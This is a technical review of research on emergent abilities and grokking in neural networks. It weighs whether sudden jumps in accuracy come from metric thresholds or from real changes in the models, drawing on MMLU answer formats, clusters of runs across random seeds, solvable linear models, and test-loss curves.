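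Du and colleagues suggest a link with grokking. A language model may already fit some patterns in its corpus, such as addition, while it still underfits the corpus as a whole. The analogy is loose because 93.4 percent of the documents in their corpus never repeat, so the model has little chance to memorize its training data before it generalizes. A turning point of this kind has no delay between training success and test success, so it can't show whether the delay in grokking is real.

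### The answer format

At 2.2, the models may have only learned how to take the test, not gained new knowledge. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, citing earlier work, attributes emergent trends on MMLU to the answer format.

A model needs the skill of replying with one of the letters A to D and the skill of connecting each letter with the option printed beside it. Learning the first skill cannot explain the rise in accuracy from 25 percent. If the scoring compares only the four letters, a model that would otherwise write something else still scores 25 percent, and learning to reply with letters doesn't change that. If the scoring instead marks such a reply as wrong, the model would start near zero, but the models in this experiment started at 25 percent.

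The second skill could explain it. A model might be able to name Canberra as the capital of Australia but unable to match that answer to option C. Its accuracy and its probability for the correct letter would then both be at chance. Both would rise once it learned to match answers to letters, so the change would appear under any metric. This would be a real change in the model, but not the one the benchmark is meant to detect.

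Two other benchmarks provide some evidence against this explanation. RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, and performance on it improved from the start of training. Models with a loss above 2.2 could evidently handle a format much like MMLU's. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to RACE being easier, since it supplies the text that contains the answer. GSM8K has no answer letters, and performance on it began to improve at about the same loss as on MMLU. The four tasks are not four independent cases, because one is a translation of another. A cleaner test would put trivially easy questions into MMLU's exact format and check whether performance on those also began to improve at 2.2. Without that test, the format remains a possible contributor to the transitions on MMLU and C-Eval, but it is unlikely to be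 the only cause.

### Two clusters of training runs

Most graphs of emergence show one trained model per size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* examines what happens when researchers train the same model many times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 to 250 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed on the 40-digit numbers. At three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when they varied width instead, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, with few in between. Larger networks were in the high-accuracy group more often.

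To see how this produces emergence, suppose that successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs 5 percent, and that the share of successful runs at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The average score rises evenly, from 22 to 39, 56 and 73 percent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 percent between the second size and the third. Someone who trains a single model at each size may see one jump at any point, several jumps, or none. In the real data, too, scores rose almost linearly with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

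Since exact match could have caused the split by itself, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score, and the runs still fell into two groups. The score is the largest cross-entropy on any single token of the answer, averaged over the test problems. Like exact match, it depends on the worst token, but it has no cut-off. If two networks' losses differ by at most 0.1 on every token, their scores differ by at most 0.1, so a wide gap between the two groups must reflect a wide gap in the losses on at least some tokens.

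This is stronger evidence against the metric explanation than the turning point at 2.2, because the difference between the groups is large and not just a change of slope. However, the outcomes of individual runs differ abruptly, while the chance of a good outcome changes gradually with size. The only abrupt change in the distribution is the first appearance of successful runs, which occurs at a smaller size than the jump in the most common result.

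The split may also explain some curves that dip before they rise, a pattern Wei used as an argument against the critique. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over certain ranges of size because larger networks in those ranges succeeded less often, but the average among successful runs kept improving.

There is less evidence from real language models. Training hundreds of them from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and trained on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When MMLU questions were 5 percent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 percent, they split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25 percent or above. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored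 around chance or better.

The split at 10 percent was also present in cross-entropy, and a test for more than one peak gave p < 0.001. But the lower group consists of models that did not answer in the required format, and the upper group begins at the score for guessing. The groups therefore differ mostly in whether the models learned to reply with a letter. The result shows that even a trivial discrete difference between language models can remain under a continuous metric.

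Berti and colleagues report a result about knowledge from Gu and colleagues (2025). When a model trains on web text mixed with invented biographies, its knowledge of the biographies changes sharply with model size and with the biographies' share of the mixture, and these transitions persist in validation loss. Berti and colleagues also report an apparent counterexample from Sun and Wang (2025), who analyzed 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones and found no sharp transition on any of them. This analysis is a useful corrective to graphs of a few famous models, but it does not exclude sharp transitions in individual families, because a curve fitted to thousands of models with different designs and data will blur jumps that occur at different sizes.

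### Jumps inside a smooth average

The same blurring happens within a single training run, because the loss is an average over many examples. Suppose the examples fall into five equal groups, each requiring a different skill. Each group has a loss of 2 until the network learns its skill, and then the loss drops to 0 within a few steps. The network learns one skill every 10,000 steps.

| Training step | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Average loss |
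|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The average falls along a straight line when measured every 10,000 steps. More frequent measurements would reveal five stairs, but with 100 groups each stair would be only 0.02 high, too small to distinguish from noise. If the network learns the most common skills first, the early stairs are taller and the curve flattens, much as real loss curves do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a theory of this kind, the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023), in which models learn discrete skills that differ in how often the data require them.

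So a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that nothing abrupt happened, because averaging can hide sharp drops on individual examples. But if the average test loss drops sharply, the loss on at least some examples must drop at least as sharply, because an average cannot fall faster than its fastest-falling part.

This holds for averages over examples but not for the parts of a network, whose effects add up. If 20 attention heads each slowly raise the score of the right token by half a point, the total rises by 10 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads developed gradually and their largely additive effects combined to produce a sharp transition.

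Some changes in real language models are abrupt. According to the same survey, Chang and colleagues (2024) followed the loss on a million individual tokens of unseen text through five training runs. Some tokens' losses rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points across the runs. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found a larger event by measuring how much a model benefits from earlier text. They subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a passage from the loss on the 500th, which cancels out much of the model's general competence. This difference changed abruptly somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. The measurement doesn't involve a threshold or a product of probabilities. This is the language-model evidence closest to the setting of grokking, because it follows one network over time with a continuous score, although here too there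 is no prior period of memorization.

Olsson and colleagues knew what to look for, but *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) tries to find such events without choosing a skill beforehand. The simplest version of its method records the loss on each example throughout training and groups examples whose losses change at the same times. In a model that learns to add two three-digit numbers, these groups corresponded to digit positions in the answer.

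One example may need several skills, however. To write the tens digit of 347 + 285, the model must add 4 and 8 and also carry a 1 from the units. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each example's loss further, by direction of movement in the space of weights. They choose directions along which the loss surface curves most strongly. For each training interval, the share of the loss change that belongs to a direction is approximately

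slope × movement + ½ × curvature × movement²,

where all three quantities refer to that direction. Adding up these shares over time gives a separate loss curve for every example and direction. Grouping those curves recovered the digit positions and also the skill of carrying, which the undivided losses had not revealed. The method also found interpretable groups in a model of ordinary English.

These groups show that the model learns different things at different times, but they are weaker evidence that it learns each of them suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if, on average over a group, that moment falls where the total loss is already flat. Even a gentle curve has a moment of greatest acceleration, so the criterion locates a change without testing how sharp it is. Also, a loss curve for one direction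 does not score the model's output. Loss can fall along one direction while it rises along another, in which case the model's answer barely changes.

### A small transformer trained on Shakespeare

Hong and Hong (2025) study a different kind of hidden transition in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, for 600 epochs and with five seeds. At each checkpoint, they had it generate 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training text.

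Several statistics changed around epochs 230 to 250, while training and validation loss stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". Hong and Hong also split the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for rare, independent events. For correct words it began near 1 and ended below it, and for incorrect words it did the opposite. They argue that these results answer Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo because the statistics are continuous and independent of one another, yet all change together.

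The answer is weak on both counts. The statistics are continuous, but they describe text that the model has already written, by default by choosing the most probable character at each position. Both mechanisms in the original critique, a threshold at each character and a product over the characters of each word, therefore operate before anyone computes a statistic.

The statistics are not independent either. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of its neighbors. In a window of 21 words, the number of correct ones has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q goes from 0.05 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.05 to 0.9. The reported reversal therefore follows from correct words becoming common, without any reorganization of how the model uses them.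 The other main statistic measures how far the same counts depart from the distribution expected of rare, independent events, so it also changes with q. The calculation does not explain why the first ratio briefly returns toward 1 around epochs 230 to 250, or why there is a peak in incorrect words.

The timing is also less precise than the headline figure suggests, because the growth in correct vocabulary speeds up over epochs 250 to 400, a quarter of the run. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they studied only one architecture and one dataset, and that a different way of choosing characters might shift the transition. Results are similar across five seeds, so something does happen at about that time. Tracking the probability that the network assigns to "u" after "yo" in unseen text could show whether the change is abrupt in the model or only in the text it generates.

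## Solvable models: when grokking is only a threshold being crossed, and when it is not

In a language model, nobody can write down the quantity that a test score is supposed to track, so it is hard to tell whether a jump comes from how the score is defined or from a change in the model. Solvable models avoid this problem because they are simple enough that we can calculate their loss and accuracy at every moment of training. Several of them grok, but for different reasons. Some do so only because a slowly shrinking error passes a cut-off that the researchers chose, while in others the network learns a useful feature late, and its test loss rises and falls accordingly.

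### One error, measured in two ways

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) studied nearly the simplest possible case. A fixed "teacher" multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. A "student" of the same form learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs from N examples, with inputs drawn at random from a normal distribution. The student has no hidden layers and only has to learn d weights.

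Let D be the vector of differences between the student's weights and the teacher's. The student's error on an input x is D·x, the sum of these differences multiplied by the matching inputs. The average squared error over all possible inputs is

test loss = D₁² + D₂² + … + D_d².

The average over the N training examples is a different number, because a finite sample varies more in some directions than in others. If the axes lie along these directions and νᵢ is the variance of the training inputs along axis i, then

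training loss = ν₁D₁² + ν₂D₂² + … + ν_dD_d².

The two losses thus measure the same vector D with different weightings. Training by gradient descent with a small learning rate η shrinks each component at its own pace:

Dᵢ(t) = Dᵢ(0) exp(−2ηνᵢt).

νᵢ is small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. An error in such a direction barely affects the training loss, so training corrects it slowly, but it contributes fully to the loss on new inputs. The test loss therefore lags behind the training loss. It never rises, because no component of D grows.

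The lag depends mainly on λ = d/N, the number of weights per training example. For large samples, the variances lie between (1 − √λ)² and (1 + √λ)², a result from random matrix theory. With ten examples per weight (λ = 0.1), the smallest variance is 0.47. With λ = 0.9 it is 0.0026, so an error in that direction counts 1/380 as much in the training loss as in the test loss. It also shrinks 1/380 as fast as an error in a direction of variance 1. If λ is above 1, there are fewer examples than weights and some variances are exactly zero. The test loss, which starts at 1, then never falls below 1 − 1/λ.

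The student outputs a number, so accuracy requires a rule for when a number is close enough. Levi and colleagues took theirs from earlier work by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark: an answer is right if its squared error is less than ε. Across inputs, the error D·x follows a normal distribution whose variance is the loss L. Therefore

accuracy = Erf(√(ε / 2L)),

where Erf, the error function, gives the probability that a normal variable falls within a certain distance of its mean. The same formula holds for training and test data. Accuracy reaches 95 percent when the loss has fallen to ε/4.

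### The delay formula

Late in training, the slowest directions dominate both losses, and Levi and colleagues derive the approximations

training loss ≈ exp(−4η(1 − √λ)²t) / (16√π λ^(3/4) (ηt)^(3/2)),

test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √λ)².

The test loss is then a fixed multiple of the training loss. Ignore the slowly changing factor (ηt)^(3/2) for a moment, so that both losses fall exponentially. An exponentially falling quantity always takes the same time to fall by a given factor, so the delay is the time needed to fall by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)² at the rate 4η(1 − √λ)²:

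delay ≈ log(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

With η = 0.01, this gives about 41 steps for λ = 0.1, 716 for λ = 0.5 and 56,400 for λ = 0.9. The gap does not depend on the threshold ε, because a stricter threshold delays the rise in training and test accuracy by the same number of steps.

That cancellation is exact only as ε approaches zero. The factor (ηt)^(3/2) also differs between the two crossing times, and keeping it gives

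delay = [2 log(1/(1 − √λ)) − 1.5 log(t_test/t_train)] / (4η(1 − √λ)²).

The correction is small when the ratio of the two times is close to 1, which it is not near λ = 0.9. The table uses the approximate losses above with ε = 10^-3, the threshold in most of the paper's experiments.

| λ | Steps to 95% training accuracy | Steps to 95% test accuracy | Delay | Short formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 280 | 310 | 32 | 41 |
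| 0.5 | 730 | 1,220 | 490 | 716 |
| 0.9 | 2,400 | 25,300 | 23,000 | 56,400 |

For λ = 0.9, the short formula overstates the delay by a factor of about two and a half. A fuller expression for the test loss in the paper's appendix gives an even shorter delay, about 20,500 steps. In practice, the threshold affects the delay. With ε = 10^-6 the delay is 44,000 steps, and the short formula comes within 10 percent only once ε is down to around 10^-10. But the test loss never crosses the threshold first, whatever the threshold is, because it never drops below the training loss.

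### What the threshold adds

Levi and colleagues call grokking in this setting "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". Nothing happens to the student when its loss passes ε/4, and they see no transition from memorization to understanding. Their formulas support this. With λ = 0.9, training accuracy reaches 95 percent at about step 2,400. Test accuracy is then 17 percent, which looks like memorization, but test loss has already fallen by 98 percent, from 1 to 0.022. Most of the rise in test accuracy comes from removing the remaining error.

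The word "artifact" fits the delay less well, because the test loss reaches any given level below the starting value later than the training loss does. This holds without any rule for counting answers as right or wrong.

Accuracy rises less abruptly than the paper's phrase "sharp increase" suggests. The error function is a gradual threshold, so the loss must fall about 170-fold for accuracy to rise from 10 to 90 percent. By the fuller expression, test accuracy for λ = 0.9 is 35 percent at step 7,000, 56 percent at step 12,000, 78 percent at step 17,000 and 95 percent near step 23,000. These points form almost a straight line on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the rise from 17 to 95 percent fits within a single tenfold interval and looks like a late jump, so the suddenness in this example comes more from the axis than from the metric.

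Other changes to the set-up have the same effect on accuracy as moving the threshold. If the student's initial weights are α times as large, both losses grow by a factor of (1 + α²)/2, which is equivalent to dividing ε by that factor. Weights ten times as large therefore make the threshold about 50 times stricter. Increasing the number of outputs has the opposite effect, because Levi and colleagues scale the initial weights so that the loss starts at 1 divided by the number of outputs. With several thousand outputs and ε = 10^-3, nearly every answer counts as correct before training begins, so no grokking appears, although the test loss still lags.

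With weight decay, the choice of threshold can even determine whether the student counts as generalizing. Weight decay stops both losses from reaching zero, and in the long run the test loss settles at 1/(1 − λ)² times the training loss, or 100 times for λ = 0.9. If the loss required for 95 percent accuracy lies between the two, the student reaches that accuracy on its training data but never on the test data. Under a sufficiently loose threshold, the same run would count as grokking. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), that a regression task can seem to show grokking at some thresholds and not at others.

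### Delays that need no chosen accuracy threshold

A linear model can also show a much starker gap between the losses themselves. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, consider a student with more weights than training examples, trained with weight decay. The training examples constrain only some directions in the space of weights. In the remaining directions the student keeps its random initial values, which do not affect its training outputs but spoil its answers to new inputs. Only weight decay removes them. If γ is the strength of the weight decay, the part of the test loss that they cause shrinks in proportion to

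(1 − ηγ)^(2t).

Halving γ therefore roughly doubles the time the test loss takes to fall, but hardly changes the time the training loss takes. A small enough γ can make the delay arbitrarily long.

In their standard experiment, Xu and colleagues use 100 examples, 1,000 weights, η = 1 and γ = 10^-4, and count a loss below 0.01 as low. In a rough calculation from these values, the training loss falls below 0.01 after about 200 steps, while the test loss is still near 0.9 and takes more than 20,000 steps to reach 0.01. The theorem guarantees at least 12,000 steps. The calculation doesn't involve accuracy, so an accuracy metric cannot have produced this delay.

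The late change is modest, though. In this experiment the teacher's outputs are so small that a student that always answered zero would have a test loss of 0.001, well below the cut-off of 0.01. To reach the cut-off, the student's random initial weights must have faded, but the student need not have learned much about the teacher. The test loss also declines exponentially throughout, fastest at the beginning, rather than falling abruptly. The long flat stretch in the usual plot comes from the logarithmic time axis.

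The choice of 0.01 may be as arbitrary as that of ε, but classification between two classes requires no chosen threshold, because an answer is right when the network's output has the correct sign. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find a delay in this setting. Their student separates two classes with a boundary w·x + b = 0, and the best boundary for their data passes through the origin (b = 0). Early in training, all the examples influence b. Later, the examples closest to the boundary dominate. If more of them belong to one class than the other, they push b away from zero, a phase that Vedantam and colleagues call unlearning.

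The boundary recovers very slowly. Its distance from the origin is |b|/|w|, where |b| settles at a constant and |w| grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In the meantime, the student can classify all its training examples correctly but misclassify new ones that lie between its boundary and the best one.

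Vedantam and colleagues write that their delay, unlike the one in the student-teacher result, "persists in the accuracy itself". They inaccurately describe the earlier delay as a gap between training loss and test accuracy, but Levi and colleagues compare training accuracy with test accuracy. The important difference is that accuracy in the newer result depends on a sign, which is a natural threshold, unlike the ε that Levi and colleagues use.

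### A useful feature that grows late

In the models so far, training either reduces an error at different speeds in different directions or removes what remains of a poor initialization. Gning and Dohmatob analyze a network that must learn something useful while fitting something useless.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1. One input feature equals a·y, where a is a small positive number, so this feature determines the label perfectly but is faint. The other d features are random noise, unrelated to the label. The network's output is

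f = θy + w·z,

where z stands for the noise features and w for their weights. The coefficient θ equals a·u·v, the faint signal multiplied by two trainable weights. The ideal solution has θ = 1 and w = 0.

The network classifies a new example correctly when f has the same sign as y. Since w·z is normal with standard deviation |w|,

test accuracy = Φ(θ/|w|),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. A network with a small θ can therefore score well if |w| is smaller still, and a network with a substantial θ can do badly if |w| is large.

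Training has a fast stage and a slow one. In a finite sample, some of the noise features match the labels by chance, and because they are much stronger than the useful feature, the network fits them first. With n training examples, they account for a share d/n of the squared error that θ leaves. The useful feature grows later, because its signal is faint and because u and v each grow at a rate proportional to the other. Without weight decay, θ follows a logistic curve:

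dθ/dt = 2a(1 − d/n) θ(1 − θ).

Growth is slow while θ is small, fastest at θ = 0.5, and slow again near 1.

Gning and Dohmatob follow the test accuracy and do not calculate the test loss, but it takes only two lines. The error on a new example is f − y = (θ − 1)y + w·z. The two terms are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add:

mean squared test error = (1 − θ)² + |w|².

The paper proves that after the fast stage |w|² is close to (1 − θ)² times (d/n)/(1 − d/n). When d/n = 0.9, the second factor is 9, so the test error is about 10(1 − θ)². Without the noise features it would be (1 − θ)². If w starts at zero, the fast stage multiplies the test error by about ten. The paper's simulations start with |w| = 1, and from that starting point the increase is about 4.5-fold when θ = 0.1.

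The table follows that second case. Training error here is also a mean square.

| Stage | θ | Test accuracy | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 54% | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| After the fast stage | 0.10 | 51% | 8.1 | 0.081 |
| Feature half learned | 0.50 | 63% | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| | 0.70 | 78% | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| | 0.83 | 95% | 0.29 | 0.0029 |
| Nearly finished | 0.95 | 100% | 0.025 | 0.00025 |

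A network that always answered zero would have a test error of 1, so after the fast stage this network's error is eight times that of one that has learned nothing. These values hold in the limit of a very faint signal. If a is 0.01, for instance, θ begins to grow before the slowest noise weights settle, and the peak is somewhat lower.

Levi's student cannot produce a reversal like this. Its weights can represent everything in the teacher's labels, so each correction brings them closer to the teacher's. Here, the noise weights should end up at zero, but the training data push them away from zero while θ is too small. The part of the label that θ does not yet explain affects w in the same way random label errors would.

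The guarantee that test loss never rises depends on clean labels. Levi and colleagues write that noise in the training labels would not change the student's dynamics, but this seems to be a mistake, because such noise enters the gradient. By standard least-squares theory, fitting labels with noise of variance σ² eventually adds σ²λ/(1 − λ) to the test loss. For λ = 0.9 this is 9σ², the same multiplier as in Gning and Dohmatob's model. Their model differs in that the disturbance disappears once the network has learned the useful feature.

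Accuracy still makes the improvement look later than it is. When θ reaches 0.5, the test error has already fallen by 69 percent from its plateau, but test accuracy has risen only from 51 to 63 percent. But the test error itself can also stay flat for a long time and then drop, even on an ordinary time axis. With ℓ = 1/(2a(1 − d/n)) as the unit of time and d/n = 0.9, the test error falls from 90 to 10 percent of its plateau in 3.7ℓ, however small the starting value θ₀ is. The wait before that fall grows with log(1/θ₀) and is 10.9ℓ when θ₀ = 10^-6. Gning and Dohmatob's simulations with 400 examples and 360 noise features confirm that the time to 95 percent test accuracy grows linearly with log(1/θ₀).

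Even this drop does not come from a mechanism switching on at a particular moment. While θ is small, it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so a plot of log θ would climb steadily through the whole plateau. But θ is close to zero during the plateau and close to 1 after it, so the late improvement reflects a late change in the network's behavior, not just the crossing of a threshold.

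A model can also learn much of the feature well before it does well on the test. In one set of simulations with 395 noise features and 400 examples, |w|² is about 79(1 − θ)². Test accuracy is only about 54 percent when θ reaches 0.5, and it doesn't reach 95 percent until θ is 0.94. A researcher who defined generalization as having learned half the feature would date it much earlier than one who used test accuracy.

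### Incomplete memorization

Before the useful feature grows, the network in the table gets about 99.96 percent of its training examples right, which most people would call memorization, but its training error is still 0.081. From then on, training error and test error fall by the same factor, because both are proportional to (1 − θ)². The training error looks like a flat line at zero when plotted on the same linear axis as a test error of 8.1, but on a logarithmic vertical axis the two curves fall in parallel. Carvalho and colleagues' definition of grokking requires the training loss to converge first, so whether this run meets it depends on how small a remaining error counts as convergence.

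Whether a model counts as having memorized its training data thus also depends on a threshold. With only half as many noise features as examples, and θ again starting at 0.1, training accuracy is 89 percent after the fast stage. It doesn't reach 99 percent, the cut-off in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, until test accuracy is about 75 percent. The mechanism is the same as before, but the run now looks like ordinary learning with a slight lag.

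The leftover training error also drives the late improvement. The growth rate of θ contains the factor 1 − d/n, which is the share of the squared error that the noise features cannot fit. If there are more noise features than examples, they fit the labels completely, no error remains to increase θ, and test accuracy stays near chance. Levi's student likewise stops improving on new inputs when λ exceeds 1. In Xu and colleagues' model, however, the student can fit its training data almost perfectly and still improve later, because weight decay continues to change the weights.

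### From solvable models to trained networks

A solvable model can prove that a mechanism is enough to produce grokking, but not that the mechanism is at work in a particular transformer, and each of these models omits something that may matter there. In Levi and colleagues' model, accuracy is an explicit function of the loss, which they call a "useful peculiarity". In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the loss can get worse while accuracy stays the same. Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinai moved closer to that case by studying logistic regression in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024), but logistic regression is a linear classifier, and they did not study a nonlinear version, which they consider closer to deep learning in practice. Gning and Dohmatob give their model the useful feature, so training only has to amplify it, whereas a transformer that learns division modulo 97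 from arbitrary symbols has to construct its features first. Gning and Dohmatob name the discovery of features as the natural next problem.

Some evidence suggests that the results extend beyond linear models. Levi and colleagues' predictions fit a network with one hidden layer of 200 nonlinear units. Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of a two-layer nonlinear network and found that its delay depended on weight decay, sample size and initial scale roughly as their theory predicts. But the task was to output zero for every input, so the network could again succeed by losing the influence of its initial weights, without discovering anything.

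Similar accuracy curves are poor evidence for any of these mechanisms, since all of them can produce success on training data followed by success on test data. They differ in how test loss changes and in whether they need weight decay. Power and colleagues' division run grokked with weight decay switched off, so explicit weight decay shrinking the initial weights cannot explain it. Its test loss also rose before it fell, which cannot happen in Levi and colleagues' model when the student learns from clean labels. Both observations are compatible with a network learning a useful feature after fitting misleading ones, but also with any other account in which early fitting makes predictions on new data worse and later training corrects them.

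## Loss and accuracy recorded in the same training run

Two of the critique's premises do not hold for the division run, because its answers are single tokens and its test set has thousands of questions. Even a rise in test accuracy from 1.0 to 1.5 percent would add about 22 right answers, roughly three times the random fluctuation expected from guessing. Both premises also fail for the modular addition networks in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Those networks give single-token answers, and their test set contains the 8,938 pairs of numbers left out of training.

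The remaining premise is that some continuous quantity improves steadily on the test questions while accuracy stays flat. Test loss is the obvious candidate, and both groups recorded it alongside accuracy.

### Test loss in two sets of transformers

In the division run, Power and colleagues found that test loss increased from about step 10^2 to about step 10^5, then began to fall. They computed the loss only on the answer token, so it isn't averaged with the loss on easier tokens. The increase started before training accuracy was nearly perfect and ended at about the step where test accuracy first rose above chance. By both metrics, generalization therefore began at roughly the same time.

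Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic by edit distance showed that the smaller models were already improving while exact match stayed near zero. In the division run, however, the continuous metric, average test loss, shows the network getting worse. If the network was also improving in some hidden way before step 10^5, that metric does not show it.

Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. They trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with strong weight decay. The network they analyzed most closely had memorized its training data by epoch 1,400. Its test loss stayed high and flat until about epoch 9,400, then dropped over the next 4,600 epochs. The final test loss was 2.4 × 10^-7, compared with 4.73 for a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks with other random seeds memorized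 their training data by about the same epoch and ended with almost the same test loss, but the drop came at a different time in each.

In these runs, the loss itself shows a delay of thousands of epochs. The abruptness is less striking, because the drop in the main run took about half as long as all the training before it. The loss also has no rise between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 comparable to the long climb in the division run.

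### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Cross-entropy can distort a curve too. A network outputs a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(answer i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n)).

Doubling every logit makes the probabilities more extreme but doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. If the correct answer's logit is 7 below the highest one, the loss on that question is about 7, and doubling the logits raises it to about 14.

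The table shows four metrics for a test of 100 division questions. The "confident" networks assign a probability of 0.999999 to their chosen answer. When that answer is wrong, they assign the remaining 0.000001 to the correct one.

| Network | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Mean probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all answers | 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
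| Confident, 1 right | 1% | 13.7 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| Confident, 30 right | 30% | 9.7 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Same 30 right, logits halved | 30% | 4.8 | 1.40 | 0.30 |

A network that moves from the first row to the third answers 29 more questions correctly, but its cross-entropy doubles. Moving from the third row to the fourth halves the cross-entropy without changing any answers.

Something like this happens in networks that grok. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on modular addition with cross-entropy and no weight decay. Once training accuracy reached 100 percent, the updates mostly scaled up the logits. This doesn't change the network's predictions, but it lowers the training loss, because every training answer is already right, and raises the loss on test questions that the network gets wrong. The division run also used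 cross-entropy without weight decay, so growing logits probably account for part of the long climb in its test loss.

Overconfidence of this kind comes from training repeatedly on the same limited data. In *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021), networks that minimized cross-entropy on an endless supply of fresh labels were well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they stated matched how often they were right. Networks trained on finite data were well calibrated only in the first stages of training, before memorization. Similarly, in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.204 in a language model that had memorized too much and 0.145 in a normal one.

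So the reversal in cross-entropy is weak evidence that a network is losing ability, but the late fall is better evidence that it gains some. If the network's outputs carry no information about the correct answers to new questions, its average cross-entropy on division modulo 97 cannot be lower than 4.57, the value when all its logits are zero. Reduced confidence alone can bring the loss down only to that level, so a test loss near zero requires the network to predict the correct answers.

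Average cross-entropy can also hide gradual progress on some of the questions. If the correct answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.4 on half the questions and falls to one in a billion on the rest, average cross-entropy rises from 4.6 to 10.8. Accuracy could stay near zero throughout, because a correct answer with probability 0.4 still loses to a wrong answer with probability 0.5. The mean probability of the correct answer would show the progress, rising from 0.01 to 0.2. Nobody seems to have published a grokking run re-scored with this mean probability or with a true Brier score.

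Such a re-scoring would probably show the mean probability of the correct answer jumping when accuracy jumps. A network with large logits puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so the correct answer's probability is near 1 or near 0, and the mean almost equals the accuracy, as in the last three rows of the table. That jump would not settle whether grokking is a metric artifact, because softmax itself acts as a soft threshold when the logits are large. The margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest of the others, has no such threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that grokking experiments report margins and cross-entropy as well as accuracy. For a confidently wrong answer, the cross-entropy is about equal to the size of the negative margin. A cross-entropy curve before grokking therefore shows approximately how far the correct answers' logits trail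 the highest ones, although the scale of the logits still inflates it.

### Networks trained with squared error

Squared error avoids the problem of ever-growing logits. The target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so an output of 5 for the correct answer has a higher loss than an output of 1. With these targets, squared error is the Brier score without the requirement that the outputs be probabilities.

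Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a two-layer network on mean squared error by plain gradient descent, with no weight decay or other regularization. Training loss declined, while test loss climbed to a maximum just before test accuracy rose sharply, and then fell. When a network never generalized, its test loss stayed at the maximum. Gromov reports that this general pattern did not seem to depend on the optimizer, the loss function or the modular operation. Because this network was trained on mean squared error, the rise and fall in its test loss cannot come from the endless logit growth that training on cross-entropy can cause.

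An appendix to *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* contains the most direct comparison of the two metrics. Kumar and colleagues trained a similar network, with 100 hidden units, squared error and no weight decay, to add modulo a small prime, and plotted accuracy and loss from the same run. Training accuracy became perfect at about epoch 2,000, when training loss was about 0.06 and still falling toward zero. Test loss fell below 0.06 only between epochs 3,000 and 4,000, when test accuracy also rose.

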